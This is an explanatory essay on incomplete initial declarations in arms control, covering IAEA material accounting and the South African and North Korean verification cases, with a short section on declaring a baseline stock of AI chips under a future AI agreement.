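# Incomplete first declarations in arms control, and a baseline for AI chips already in use

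## What a first declaration is for and how it is tested

An initial declaration is a state's first statement, under an arms control agreement, of the weapons, material or equipment it already holds. Agreements that limit or ban something usually begin with one. States that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons report their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report their stocks and production plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find, and the quantity they can confirm becomes the baseline against which they measure every later change.

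Past declarations have varied in how well they held up. South Africa's 1991 declaration largely did, while North Korea's 1992 declaration did not match the inspectors' measurements. Inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's 2002 declaration, and Syria's 2013 declaration was still being corrected in 2026. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set a related task for tanks, artillery and aircraft already in service.

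Asking the inspected state to write the list is practical because its officials know what they hold and where, while foreign inspectors start with little information. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board of Governors (the member states that supervise the agency) in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blind. A declaration gives inspectors addresses to visit. It also commits the government to a figure, so material missing from the list counts as a breach, whatever the government meant to do with it.

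### How an error in the opening figure travels

Nuclear inspectors follow material much as an auditor follows the goods in a warehouse. In the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for safeguards agreements under the NPT, this accounting is the measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as complements. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, gives the sum as

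MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical stock at the beginning of a period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between the stock calculated from the records and the stock on hand. The whole account is called a material balance. Each closing count becomes the opening count of the next period, so a mistake at the start carries into every later period.

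Suppose a state owns 1,000 machines of a controlled type. It declares 900 and keeps the other 100 in a building that is not on its list. Over the next three years it reports every purchase and disposal honestly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 900 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
| Added | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Removed | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Stock according to the books | 1,050 | 1,100 | 900 |
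| Inspectors' closing count | 1,050 | 1,100 | 900 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock the state really owns | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

All three balances close perfectly, yet each gives a figure that is 100 too low. More years of good bookkeeping would not help, because the account only compares declared stock with declared stock. The error also matters more as an agreement requires deeper cuts. The hidden machines are a tenth of the true stock at first, but they become half of it if the state cuts its declared stock to 100, and all of it if the state cuts its declared stock to zero.

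An opening figure can also be too high. Suppose the state declares 1,000 machines but has only 900, because it scrapped 100 of them years ago and kept no records. The first count comes up 100 short. The next year's balance opens at 900 and closes, so the unexplained shortfall disappears from the annual figure. The glossary also defines a cumulative MUF, summed over several periods, in which the 100 would remain. Inspectors would find it hard to tell this careless state from one that had moved 100 machines to a secret store, because in both cases the records don't show what happened to the missing machines.

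How much a gap means depends on what the inspectors are counting. For whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the glossary treats any MUF other than zero as a sign of a problem, perhaps only an accounting mistake. Powders and liquids always leave some difference because every measurement has an error. The expected uncertainty in closing a balance is 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, it is 1 per cent, or ten kilograms on a balance of one tonne.

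### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors test a declaration for correctness and completeness. It is correct if everything the state declared is really there and is as described, and complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared. The declaration of 900 machines in the example would be correct but incomplete.

Correctness is easier to verify than completeness because inspectors only have to check what is on the list, and a random sample can be enough. If 45 of the 900 declared machines were missing or fake, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 96 per cent. Sites may try to cheat, for example by lending each other material so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both sites at the same time or nearly so. These are problems of method, which more effort reduces.

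Checking more of the listed machines does not test whether the list is complete. Random sampling gives each listed machine an equal chance of selection, so an unlisted machine in an unlisted building cannot be selected, whether inspectors check 60 machines or all 900. Inspectors can find a surplus by counting the machines at a declared site, so counting does test completeness at that site. The IAEA's objectives follow the same division. In a state under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors try to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Only the third objective takes them beyond declared sites.

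Completeness also depends on the legal definition of what must be declared. Under the 1972 model, safeguards do not apply to material still in mining or ore processing, so a state's initial report can be complete without listing ore. If an agreement's definition were vague, inspectors and governments would argue over whether a missing item was hidden or exempt.

### The IAEA's duty to look for what is missing

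For its first twenty years under the NPT, the IAEA mostly tested whether declarations were correct. Its inspectors worked facility by facility, comparing declared material with the operators' books. They looked for undeclared production at declared plants, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. In 1991 the agency uncovered a clandestine nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The discovery forced the question of whether the IAEA had the authority to check that a declaration was complete, which its earlier practice had left unaddressed.

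The Board of Governors concluded that existing agreements already gave the IAEA the authority to check for material a state had not reported. The argument starts with the 1972 model agreement, in which the state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) on its territory or under its control. The next paragraph of the model gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. The drafters considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state reported.

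The procedures fit this reading. The state must send an initial report on all nuclear material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and must do so within 30 days of that date. The IAEA may then make ad hoc inspections to verify the report. Inspectors may go anywhere the report lists nuclear material or their checks on the report suggest there is some. They can therefore gain access to a place the state never listed if an inspection of a listed one suggests that it holds nuclear material.

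If the state's information and explanations are still inadequate, the IAEA may ask for a special inspection, which can cover additional places and records. The state and the agency must consult first, and access needs the state's agreement. In urgent cases, the Board can call on the state to act without delay. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it may report the state to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the Board reported it to the Council. The IAEA writes in its history of the case that it has never been able to verify North Korea's initial report.

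Some governments have disputed the duty. One argument is that it comes only from the Additional Protocol, a later and separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access. But the Board approved the model for that protocol only in May 1997. Member states had already asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory in September 1991, and the Board had applied the same two tests to North Korea in February 1993. Another argument is that these were decisions about particular countries, but both countries had signed agreements based on the same model as everyone else's.

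Critics have also accepted that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared material but denied that they may look for such signs. Blix replied in 1995 with the old story of the person who searches for a lost key under the street lamp because the light is better there.

The objection that nobody can prove a negative has more force. Blix conceded that no system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance that a country has no undeclared activities. The IAEA aims instead for "credible" assurance, which means searching competently for the signs a hidden programme would leave and reporting that it found none. The value of such a report depends on how well the inspectors could search, and the 1972 model gives them limited means to do so. Routine inspections reach only agreed points within declared facilities, and special inspections are slow and confrontational.

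The protocol addressed this by obliging a state to describe much more of its nuclear industry, including mines, related manufacturing and research, and by letting inspectors visit many more places, normally on 24 hours' notice. The IAEA must verify completeness in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but its policy is not to report that a state has no undeclared material unless the state also has a protocol in force. In 1999 it first drew this broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

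### Evidence from beyond the list

A list cannot show what it leaves out, so checking whether it is complete requires evidence that arose independently of it. Three kinds of evidence recur in the cases.

Production records show how much of something a state should have. A reactor's operating log records how much heat the reactor has produced, which an analyst can use to calculate how much plutonium must have formed in the fuel. If the result exceeds the declared amount, the state has either left something out of its declaration or not fully explained the difference. Purchase ledgers, shipping papers and factory output serve the same purpose for other goods. The inspected state usually keeps these records, however, and may have lost, destroyed or rewritten them. Forging them is laborious because a false entry in one set of books has to agree with several others.

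Physical traces are harder to alter than written records. Processing nuclear material leaves particles on surfaces and a chemical record in waste, which inspectors can sample and compare with the history the state has given. Doubts about North Korea first arose from a mismatch between the plutonium it declared and the analysis of its waste. Inspectors can collect such samples only if they are allowed into the places where the traces are.

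Outside information includes satellite images, defectors' accounts, trade statistics and intelligence from other governments. Its main use is to tell inspectors where to look. In North Korea, satellite images helped the IAEA choose the two sites it asked to see. The danger is that an informant may want inspectors to reach a particular conclusion. Blix acknowledged this to the Board in 1991 but thought it better to examine such information critically than to refuse it. He did not want a tip to lead automatically to a demand on the state concerned.

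### AI chips as a new case

An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Because the most capable models need so much computing power, researchers have proposed checking chips and data centres to verify an AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to do this. One is to search customs records for chip imports far beyond what a country's declared facilities need. In the material balance, this measures X, the flow coming in, but not PB, the chips already in the country when the agreement begins. The comparison also works only if the list of declared facilities is complete. The paper lists using older chips as one way to evade customs analysis. Chips are discrete items, so a balance of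 them should close at zero, as it does for fuel assemblies, but the invented state above also closed its balance at zero.

News reports up to 16 November 2026, a few days before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, describe no agreement in force that requires states to declare their AI chips. The United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration on AI supply chains, covered in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI. VOA reports that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* says they will also set up working groups on weak points in the supply chain. Neither account mentions an inventory of chips.

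The talks between Washington and Beijing have a different subject. The two governments agreed on a dialogue in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, it is expected to cover an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warning of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). VOA reported that the warning channel was not yet working by mid-November.

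## South Africa, 1991: enriched uranium from a weapons programme already dismantled

South Africa secretly built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, then joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. Its initial declaration listed the enriched uranium from the bombs but did not mention the bombs. Inspectors spent the next two years working out whether the country had declared all the enriched uranium it had produced.

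The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, next to the nuclear research centre at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium with 20 per cent or more U-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most of South Africa's bombs used uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

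According to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister approved a limited weapons programme in 1974. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body responsible for enrichment, completed the first device in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, made five more at a site called the Circle and had the core of a seventh when the government ended the programme in November 1989. President F. W. de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle the weapons on 26 February 1990. Armscor melted down the highly enriched uranium and had returned all of it to the AEC by 6 September 1991. The country's safeguards agreement entered into force ten days later.

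In *South Africa*, an intelligence brief dated 11 July 1991, CIA analysts thought that Pretoria had probably not decided whether to declare all its highly enriched uranium. They expected it to be reluctant to declare any that it had already made into weapon parts. By then Armscor had been sending the metal back for four months.

South Africa's initial report, which the IAEA received on 30 October 1991, listed the country's nuclear material as of 30 September. It included a large stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that no inspector had seen before. South Africa has never published the amount. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, Albright (2015) estimates that the pilot plant made a total of about 990 kilograms of HEU, at an average enrichment of 68 per cent. He estimates that 385 kilograms of this went into the seven weapon cores, at 55 kilograms each. Most of the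 rest was made into research reactor fuel, blended to make power station fuel, or stored.

The IAEA's member states had asked it to check that South Africa's declaration was complete as well as correct, so the inspectors needed to know how much highly enriched uranium the plant had ever produced. They had two ways to find out.

### The balance of uranium-235

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams: a product with more U-235 than the feed, and a depleted leftover called tails. The process neither creates nor destroys U-235, so the amount in the feed must equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the tails. Inspectors who know how much uranium went in, and how much U-235 stayed in the tails, can therefore calculate how much product came out:

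P = F × (f − t) / (p − t)

F is the weight of the feed and P is the weight of the product, while f, p and t are the shares of U-235 in the feed, product and tails.

In an illustrative example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and enriches it to 90 per cent. The inspectors are unsure whether the tails contain 0.30 or 0.35 per cent U-235.

| | Tails at 0.30% | Tails at 0.35% |
|---|---|---|
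| U-235 in the feed | 711 kg | 711 kg |
| U-235 in the tails | 299 kg | 349 kg |
| U-235 in the product | 412 kg | 362 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 458 kg | 403 kg |

The two answers differ by 55 kilograms, about the amount of uranium in one South African device. A state that had made 458 kilograms could declare 403, hide the rest, and make its records balance by overstating the U-235 concentration in its tails by 0.05 percentage points.

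Inspectors can normally guard against this by sampling the tails. At Valindaba the tails were hard to measure after the fact, because the AEC had treated them as nearly worthless. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, combined the AEC's disclosures with figures from other sources. The plant had left about 371 tonnes of tails in some 600 cylinders. Workers had filled each cylinder in layers, and over the years the U-235 content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. The AEC gave the average as 0.456 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 of a percentage point. Two standard deviations across 371 tonnes came to 526 kilograms of U-235, or roughly ten bombs' worth, so the material balance could not have shown whether enough uranium for one bomb, or even several, was missing.

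The AEC had also calculated its own figure for material unaccounted for each year, mainly for financial audits. Plant managers had been unwilling to stop production so that staff could drain the equipment and measure its contents, and staff often lacked suitable instruments. The inspectors obtained the annual figures but left them out of their evaluation.

### Reconstructing fifteen years of operation

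The other route was to work out how much the plant could have produced, given how long and how well it had run. The former inspector who made this estimate discusses it in *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, one of a series of interviews recorded by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. He recalls that the state of the tails had ruled out a useful balance, so he needed records of the plant's daily operation instead.

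South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the team found these insufficient and asked for more. The AEC then added accounting records, electricity consumption data, the records of a second enrichment plant, and the history of all flows of nuclear material, including imports. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had discarded them after five years, as it was entitled to do, the inspectors would have had almost nothing with which to reconstruct the plant's early years.

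The team began by working out when the plant had run. By Cochran's count, the plant spent 27 months being completed, 25 months building up to steady operation, during which it yielded no HEU, 8 months shut down, 6 months making low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and about 115 months making HEU. HEU production stopped in August 1979, when the two gases used in the process reacted with each other, and did not resume until July 1981. Cochran's estimates imply an average output of nearly 8 kilograms a month of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If the plant had run at that rate through those 23 months, it would have made some 175 kilograms that did not appear in the declaration, enough for three devices. The inspectors therefore had to establish that the stoppage had happened.

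Electricity use is a good test of such a claim because an enrichment plant needs a lot of power to run, but the power data only began in 1980. The team also compared records of which stages were running, registers of feed and product, and records of transfers between plants. It made random checks across the whole period and looked in detail at the times when output had risen or fallen. It then had to allow for losses, since some uranium reacted chemically inside the plant and never came out as product. These losses were peculiar to the South African process, and the team relied on the AEC's old technical reports and the scientists who had worked on the problem. The inspector in the PNNL interview thinks he would have had no chance without their help.

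He also recalls that he learned the declared amount only after giving his own estimate, which made it harder for him to steer the estimate towards that amount, even unintentionally. The two figures agreed. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount in the initial report.

Because the records all came from the AEC, the team tested whether they were genuine. In PNNL's *South Africa*, from the same series, inspectors describe taking samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink. All the agencies got the same results, and the dates were right. The inspector who read through the records never doubted them, because the operators who wrote them had personal habits he thought nobody could have faked over so many pages.

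Imported uranium left a loophole that was harder to close. In 1981 the AEC had imported low-enriched uranium, outside safeguards, to make fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The kind of uranium Koeberg uses contains more than four times as much U-235 as natural uranium, so much of the enrichment work has already been done. If the AEC had fed some of the imported uranium into the pilot plant, the plant could have made more HEU than would be expected from its running time. The AEC wanted to keep its suppliers confidential and did not show the inspectors the shipping documents. The inspectors analysed samples instead and found no evidence that imported low-enriched uranium had gone into either plant.

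VERTIC (2021), a verification research group, describes South Africa as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards. Similar methods could in principle estimate how many AI chips, or other goods whose production leaves records, have been made.

### What the IAEA concluded in 1992 and 1993

In September 1992 the team reported that the U-235 balances it had calculated for the two enrichment plants did not close. The second plant was larger and designed to make low-enriched uranium for power stations. The IAEA did not publish the size of either discrepancy. It suggested that the AEC's accounting might explain them, since the AEC had weighed and analysed its enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium. The operating records agreed with one another and with the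 declared production. The team concluded that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Over four more visits, the inspectors went back over particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC staff, whose explanations removed much of the discrepancy at the pilot plant. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the plant was consistent with the uranium that had gone in, allowing for the quality of the old records. It had given the second plant lower priority, and the discrepancy there was still unresolved. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, work on the correctness of the initial report officially ended in 1995.

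Olli Heinonen's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a different reason for the agreement reached in 1993. He attributes it to the inspectors adding in HEU from the weapons programme that had gone unreported. If he means that the 1991 inventory omitted this HEU, the IAEA's account contradicts him. Its auditors traced the HEU that the AEC had supplied to Armscor and concluded that all of it was back with the AEC and under safeguards on the day the safeguards agreement entered into force.

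### What the initial report left out

In 1992, before it had learned the official history of the material it was counting, the team visited two sites later linked to the weapons programme. The inspectors had asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, because of information they had received. They found a corrugated metal building there with a large concrete ramp on its floor, and their hosts said that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. At Pelindaba they visited Building 5000, which the AEC described as an abandoned facility for reactor research. They took samples at both sites and reported no sign of weapons work. Nobody had tested a bomb at Vastrap, but South Africa had sunk two shafts there for nuclear tests in 1976 and 1977. Cochran considers Building 5000 the probable site of early weapons manufacture.

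De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Two members of the IAEA team were at the AEC that day following up the completeness questions, and they visited some of the main weapons facilities the next day. They may have been less surprised by the news than the public was. The team's leader recalls in the PNNL interview that the inspectors would otherwise have had to raise the matter themselves, because there was far more HEU than the country's research reactor could explain.

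The disclosure did not show that the declaration had broken the safeguards agreement. South Africa had built the bombs before it joined the NPT, so making them had not violated the treaty. The agreement required it to list the nuclear material it held, and the list included the bomb cores, which had been melted into ingots. As Kelley points out, the agreement did not require the government to state where the material had come from or what it had been for. By September 1991 Armscor had emptied and decontaminated the Circle, which does not appear among the facilities in the initial report. The declaration therefore left out the history of the weapons programme, but no one has proved that any material was missing.

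That history still gave the inspectors Armscor's side of the transfers, which they could compare with the AEC's. They also learned from it which buildings and people to ask about.

### Checking bombs that no longer existed

South Africa invited the IAEA to examine the former programme and let inspectors go wherever they asked. North Korea had refused them access to two sites weeks earlier. South Africa did bar questions about the programme's foreign suppliers and about the military systems that might have delivered the bombs. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who did much of this work for the IAEA, thought these limits reasonable and did not find that they hindered the work.

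The larger obstacle was that the programme's documents were missing. De Klerk had ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, and officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before he spoke to parliament. There was a good reason to destroy design information, which could help others build a bomb, and the inspectors themselves recommended that South Africa destroy the drawings, photographs and parts that still revealed the design. But officials had destroyed the first batch of documents before any inspector could read it. The first of Kelley's lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is not to destroy evidence until somebody has analysed it thoroughly.

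The inspectors' findings depended on which records had survived. The dismantling records for the HEU were detailed enough to match against the AEC's accounts. For the other parts, the team had handwritten lists of what Armscor had removed from the deliverable bombs, and logbooks showing how each bomb had been assembled. Some parts had survived, and their identification numbers matched the logbooks. Armscor had kept no records of how it dismantled the first device or the experimental ones. It also had no records for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA found nothing to suggest that much of this uranium was unaccounted for, but it could not draw up an account without records.

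The evidence on the number of bombs was stronger than these gaps suggest, because some of it came from the enrichment plant. An eighth device would have needed about 55 kilograms more HEU. Armscor could not make HEU, so the material would have had to come from Valindaba, leaving a difference between what the plant could have produced and what the AEC declared. The destruction of the weapons papers did not affect that check. The check was only as precise as the estimate of the plant's output, for which the IAEA's 1993 report gives no margin of error.

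The inspectors' own evidence has since been lost or destroyed too. In the PNNL interview, the team's leader describes how they followed trucks loaded with the remaining weapons papers into the desert and burned the papers there. He had left his notes with Blix's office for safekeeping and no longer knows where they are. According to Kelley, the IAEA lost its day-to-day files on South Africa in the late 1990s and shredded some of them after they turned up again in 2008. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work today would have to rely on summary reports and the memories of retired inspectors.

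### Waste drums and the long wait for a full conclusion

The total continued to change after 1993. Thousands of waste drums stood on a hill at Pelindaba, some holding filters and scrap with small amounts of HEU, and inspectors had to measure enough of them to estimate how much HEU they all held. Random sampling was difficult because some of the chosen drums stood at the back of the last row, and the team's leader also remembers cobras and pythons there.

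South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kilograms of HEU. Albright's later total is 993 kilograms. He attributes the difference of about 70 kilograms to material that staff recovered, identified or measured after the plant had closed, much of it in scrap, powders and filters. This material had an average enrichment of 42 per cent, so it held about 30 kilograms of U-235, less than a single weapon core contains. Some of it was too costly to recover and is probably waste. The first figure was about 7 per cent too low, apparently because of poor measurement. Later work on the drums added more HEU, though Albright believes the amount was relatively small.

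South Africa brought an additional protocol into force in 2002, which allowed the IAEA to draw its broader conclusion on all the nuclear material in the country. The IAEA first drew that conclusion in its statement for 2010, 19 years after the safeguards agreement and 17 years after it had judged the HEU declaration consistent with the plant's capacity. Inspectors were still characterising some of the HEU waste in 2012. Kelley regards the years of remaining work as an accounting problem, with no suspicion that the weapons programme might restart.

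### Remaining doubts

Cochran made the most detailed case for doubt. The AEC had said publicly that its uncertainty of 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy in U-235. Cochran inferred that the discrepancy was below 105 kilograms, and probably above 88 because the AEC would otherwise have claimed a multiple of six, though he accepted that it could be smaller. The upper figure was equivalent to about two bombs. The AEC said the missing U-235 was in the tails, which had been badly measured. Cochran replied that a better measurement might move the figure in either direction, and that only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any HEU. He suggested that the United States accept a South African offer to measure the tails more accurately.

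His statistical point is right, and the balance alone could not have settled the question. But he took his figures from a July 1993 talk by the AEC's chief executive, two months before the IAEA reported that it had substantially reduced the discrepancy. The reconstruction from operating records also did not depend on the tails. The HEU later found in scrap and filters would cover about a third of the gap, if the AEC had not already counted it. For a hidden stock to exist, the AEC must have falsified fifteen years of detailed records, in different people's handwriting and with ink of the right age, or fed the plant with uranium that it never recorded.

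Outsiders cannot check South Africa's declaration because the uranium quantities remain secret. In 2024 the responsible minister still described the enrichment level of the remaining HEU as classified, according to Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). The fullest accounts come from people who took part in the inspections, including Kelley, who writes that everything South Africa declared about its weapons work proved true "as far as could be determined".

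No international body verified that South Africa had ended its other weapons programmes, which were biological and chemical. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* (Heinonen, 2016) recounts that South Africa developed biological weapons in the 1980s and purportedly used them, in violation of the 1972 convention that bans them. The country ended its chemical weapons programme before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995.

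## North Korea, 1992: plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea's initial report of 4 May 1992 declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, too little for a bomb. By July, IAEA inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more. South Africa had answered similar doubts by opening its operating records, but North Korea provided few records, refused access to two suspected waste stores, and in 1994 unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence. Nobody outside the country has established how much plutonium it had in 1992.

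### The declaration

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. To use it in a weapon, a state has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is known as reprocessing. One run of fuel through a reprocessing plant is called a campaign.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but did not do so until 10 April 1992. Before North Korea submitted its initial report, the IAEA officially knew of only one small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from the agency's official history. The report added a fuel factory, a 5-megawatt (electric) reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that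 was in fact a reprocessing plant.

North Korea said it had used this plant for a single campaign in the spring of 1990, to reprocess damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) puts the plutonium in the rods at about 130 grams. The operators said they had recovered 90 grams and lost 40 to the waste and the equipment. Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* gives lower figures of 62 grams recovered from about 90, in 86 broken rods. Both versions imply a loss of about 30 per cent, which Albright considers high but possible for a new plant.

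Officials also told Blix, who visited that May, that they had separated a few grams in the 1970s from research reactor fuel. They said they had gone from that experiment to an industrial plant without building a pilot plant. Some outsiders suspected that an undiscovered pilot plant existed. After the visit, North Korea invited IAEA officials to see any site in the country, including sites missing from the initial report.

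### Comparing the product with the waste

The inspectors sampled the declared plutonium, the liquid waste and material left in the equipment. They also wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples with methods that were developed for the inspections in Iraq and could detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium. Former inspectors recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that North Korea agreed to the wipes voluntarily, without knowing what they could reveal.

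One test compared isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, and some of that becomes plutonium-241. The share of plutonium-240 therefore rises with burn-up, the heat the fuel has produced per tonne. For this type of reactor, Albright gives about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240 at a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, and 4.3 per cent at 600.

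Reprocessing hardly changes these shares, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Most of the plutonium in a batch of fuel ends up in the product and a little stays in the waste, but both keep the same mixture of isotopes. If North Korea had reprocessed one batch of rods in one campaign, the plutonium in its product should have matched the traces in its waste.

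The share of plutonium-240 in the waste samples and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared plutonium. Some of the waste must have come from other fuel, and the plutonium from that fuel was missing from the declaration. The declared plutonium must also have left waste that the inspectors had not seen. Blix told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match, and that there should be two more gloves to complete the pairs (IAEA, 1993).

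The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had a higher burn-up than North Korea claimed, so each rod should have contained more plutonium. The higher burn-up alone would not have changed the total much. A whole rod weighed about 6.2 kilograms, so Lewis's 86 rods would have held about 150 grams of plutonium at the concentration Albright derives from the samples, instead of the declared 90.

### Dating the separations

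The other test used americium-241 as a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which is a different element, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. From then on it builds up at a known rate:

A / P = e^(λt) − 1

A is the amount of americium-241, P is the amount of plutonium-241 that remains, and t is the time since separation in years. λ is the decay constant, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, or about 0.0485 a year. For a sample analysed in the middle of 1992, the equation gives these results:

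| Years since separation | Americium-241 relative to plutonium-241 | Date of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | mid-1992 |
| 1 | 5% | mid-1991 |
| 2 | 10% | mid-1990 |
| 3 | 16% | mid-1989 |

Inspectors calculate the separation date from the measured ratio. Albright's calculation uses a half-life of 13.2 years, which would make a separation three years earlier appear up to three months more recent than it was.

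All the plutonium from one campaign loses its americium at about the same time, so every sample should give about the same date. If North Korea's account was right, that date should have been the spring of 1990. The IAEA's measurements instead indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A surface contaminated in several campaigns would give a date between them, so mixing could hide a campaign but could not create a date later than the last one. The operators might have made 1990 plutonium look as if it dated from 1991 by purifying it again, which would restart the clock without any new fuel. But a second purification would not change the share of plutonium-240, so it could not explain the mismatch between the isotopes.

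Cleaning was the other possible explanation. The operators had used solvents in the glove boxes, and in theory these could have removed more americium than plutonium, or the reverse. The IAEA therefore took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

### North Korea's explanation of the measurements

North Korea insisted there had been only one campaign in the plant. It said the isotopes differed because waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the IAEA had misjudged the burn-up, because the control rods had been badly arranged in the reactor's early years and one side of the core had received fewer neutrons than the other.

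Both explanations were physically possible. Fuel from the research reactor would have contained a different mixture of isotopes, and burn-up does vary within a core. Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account of the reactor could resolve a few of the inconsistencies. But old waste in a tank would not explain the residue in the glove boxes, where workers handled the purified plutonium at the end of the process. Old plutonium could make a sample look older than 1990, but not as if it came from 1991. North Korea also produced few operating records to support its account.

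Blix told the Security Council that errors in initial reports were common and that inspectors normally cleared them up by looking more closely. In North Korea, some minor inconsistencies had gone away, but the major ones remained after months of questions and discussion.

### Grams or kilograms

Both tests measure ratios, so they could show that there had been other fuel and other campaigns but not the quantities involved. Blix told the Council: "Whether there are grams or kilograms the analysis cannot tell."

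Albright describes two explanations that the inspectors considered. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have reprocessed more fuel than declared from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

Outside estimates therefore depended on how much fuel North Korea had removed from that reactor before the inspectors arrived. The reactor had started up in 1986, and its core held about 48 tonnes of uranium in some 7,700 rods. American intelligence had detected a long shutdown in 1989. Les Aspin, the US defense secretary, said it lasted 100 days, but another American official later told Albright it was closer to 70. North Korea said it had removed only the damaged rods.

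Albright first worked out how much fuel the operators could have unloaded in 70 days. Judging by similar British reactors, one unloading machine could have changed about half the core in that time, and two could have changed all of it. He took the amount to be 25 to 50 tonnes. From the isotopes in the IAEA's samples, he calculated that each tonne contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, for a total of 7 to 14 kilograms. A 10 per cent loss in reprocessing would leave 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

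| Estimate | Plutonium separated by 1992 | Fuel assumed to have been reprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | about 0.09 kg | damaged rods only |
| IAEA's smaller scenario | a few tens of grams more | extra fuel from the research reactor |
| IAEA's larger scenario | possibly several kilograms more | extra fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor |
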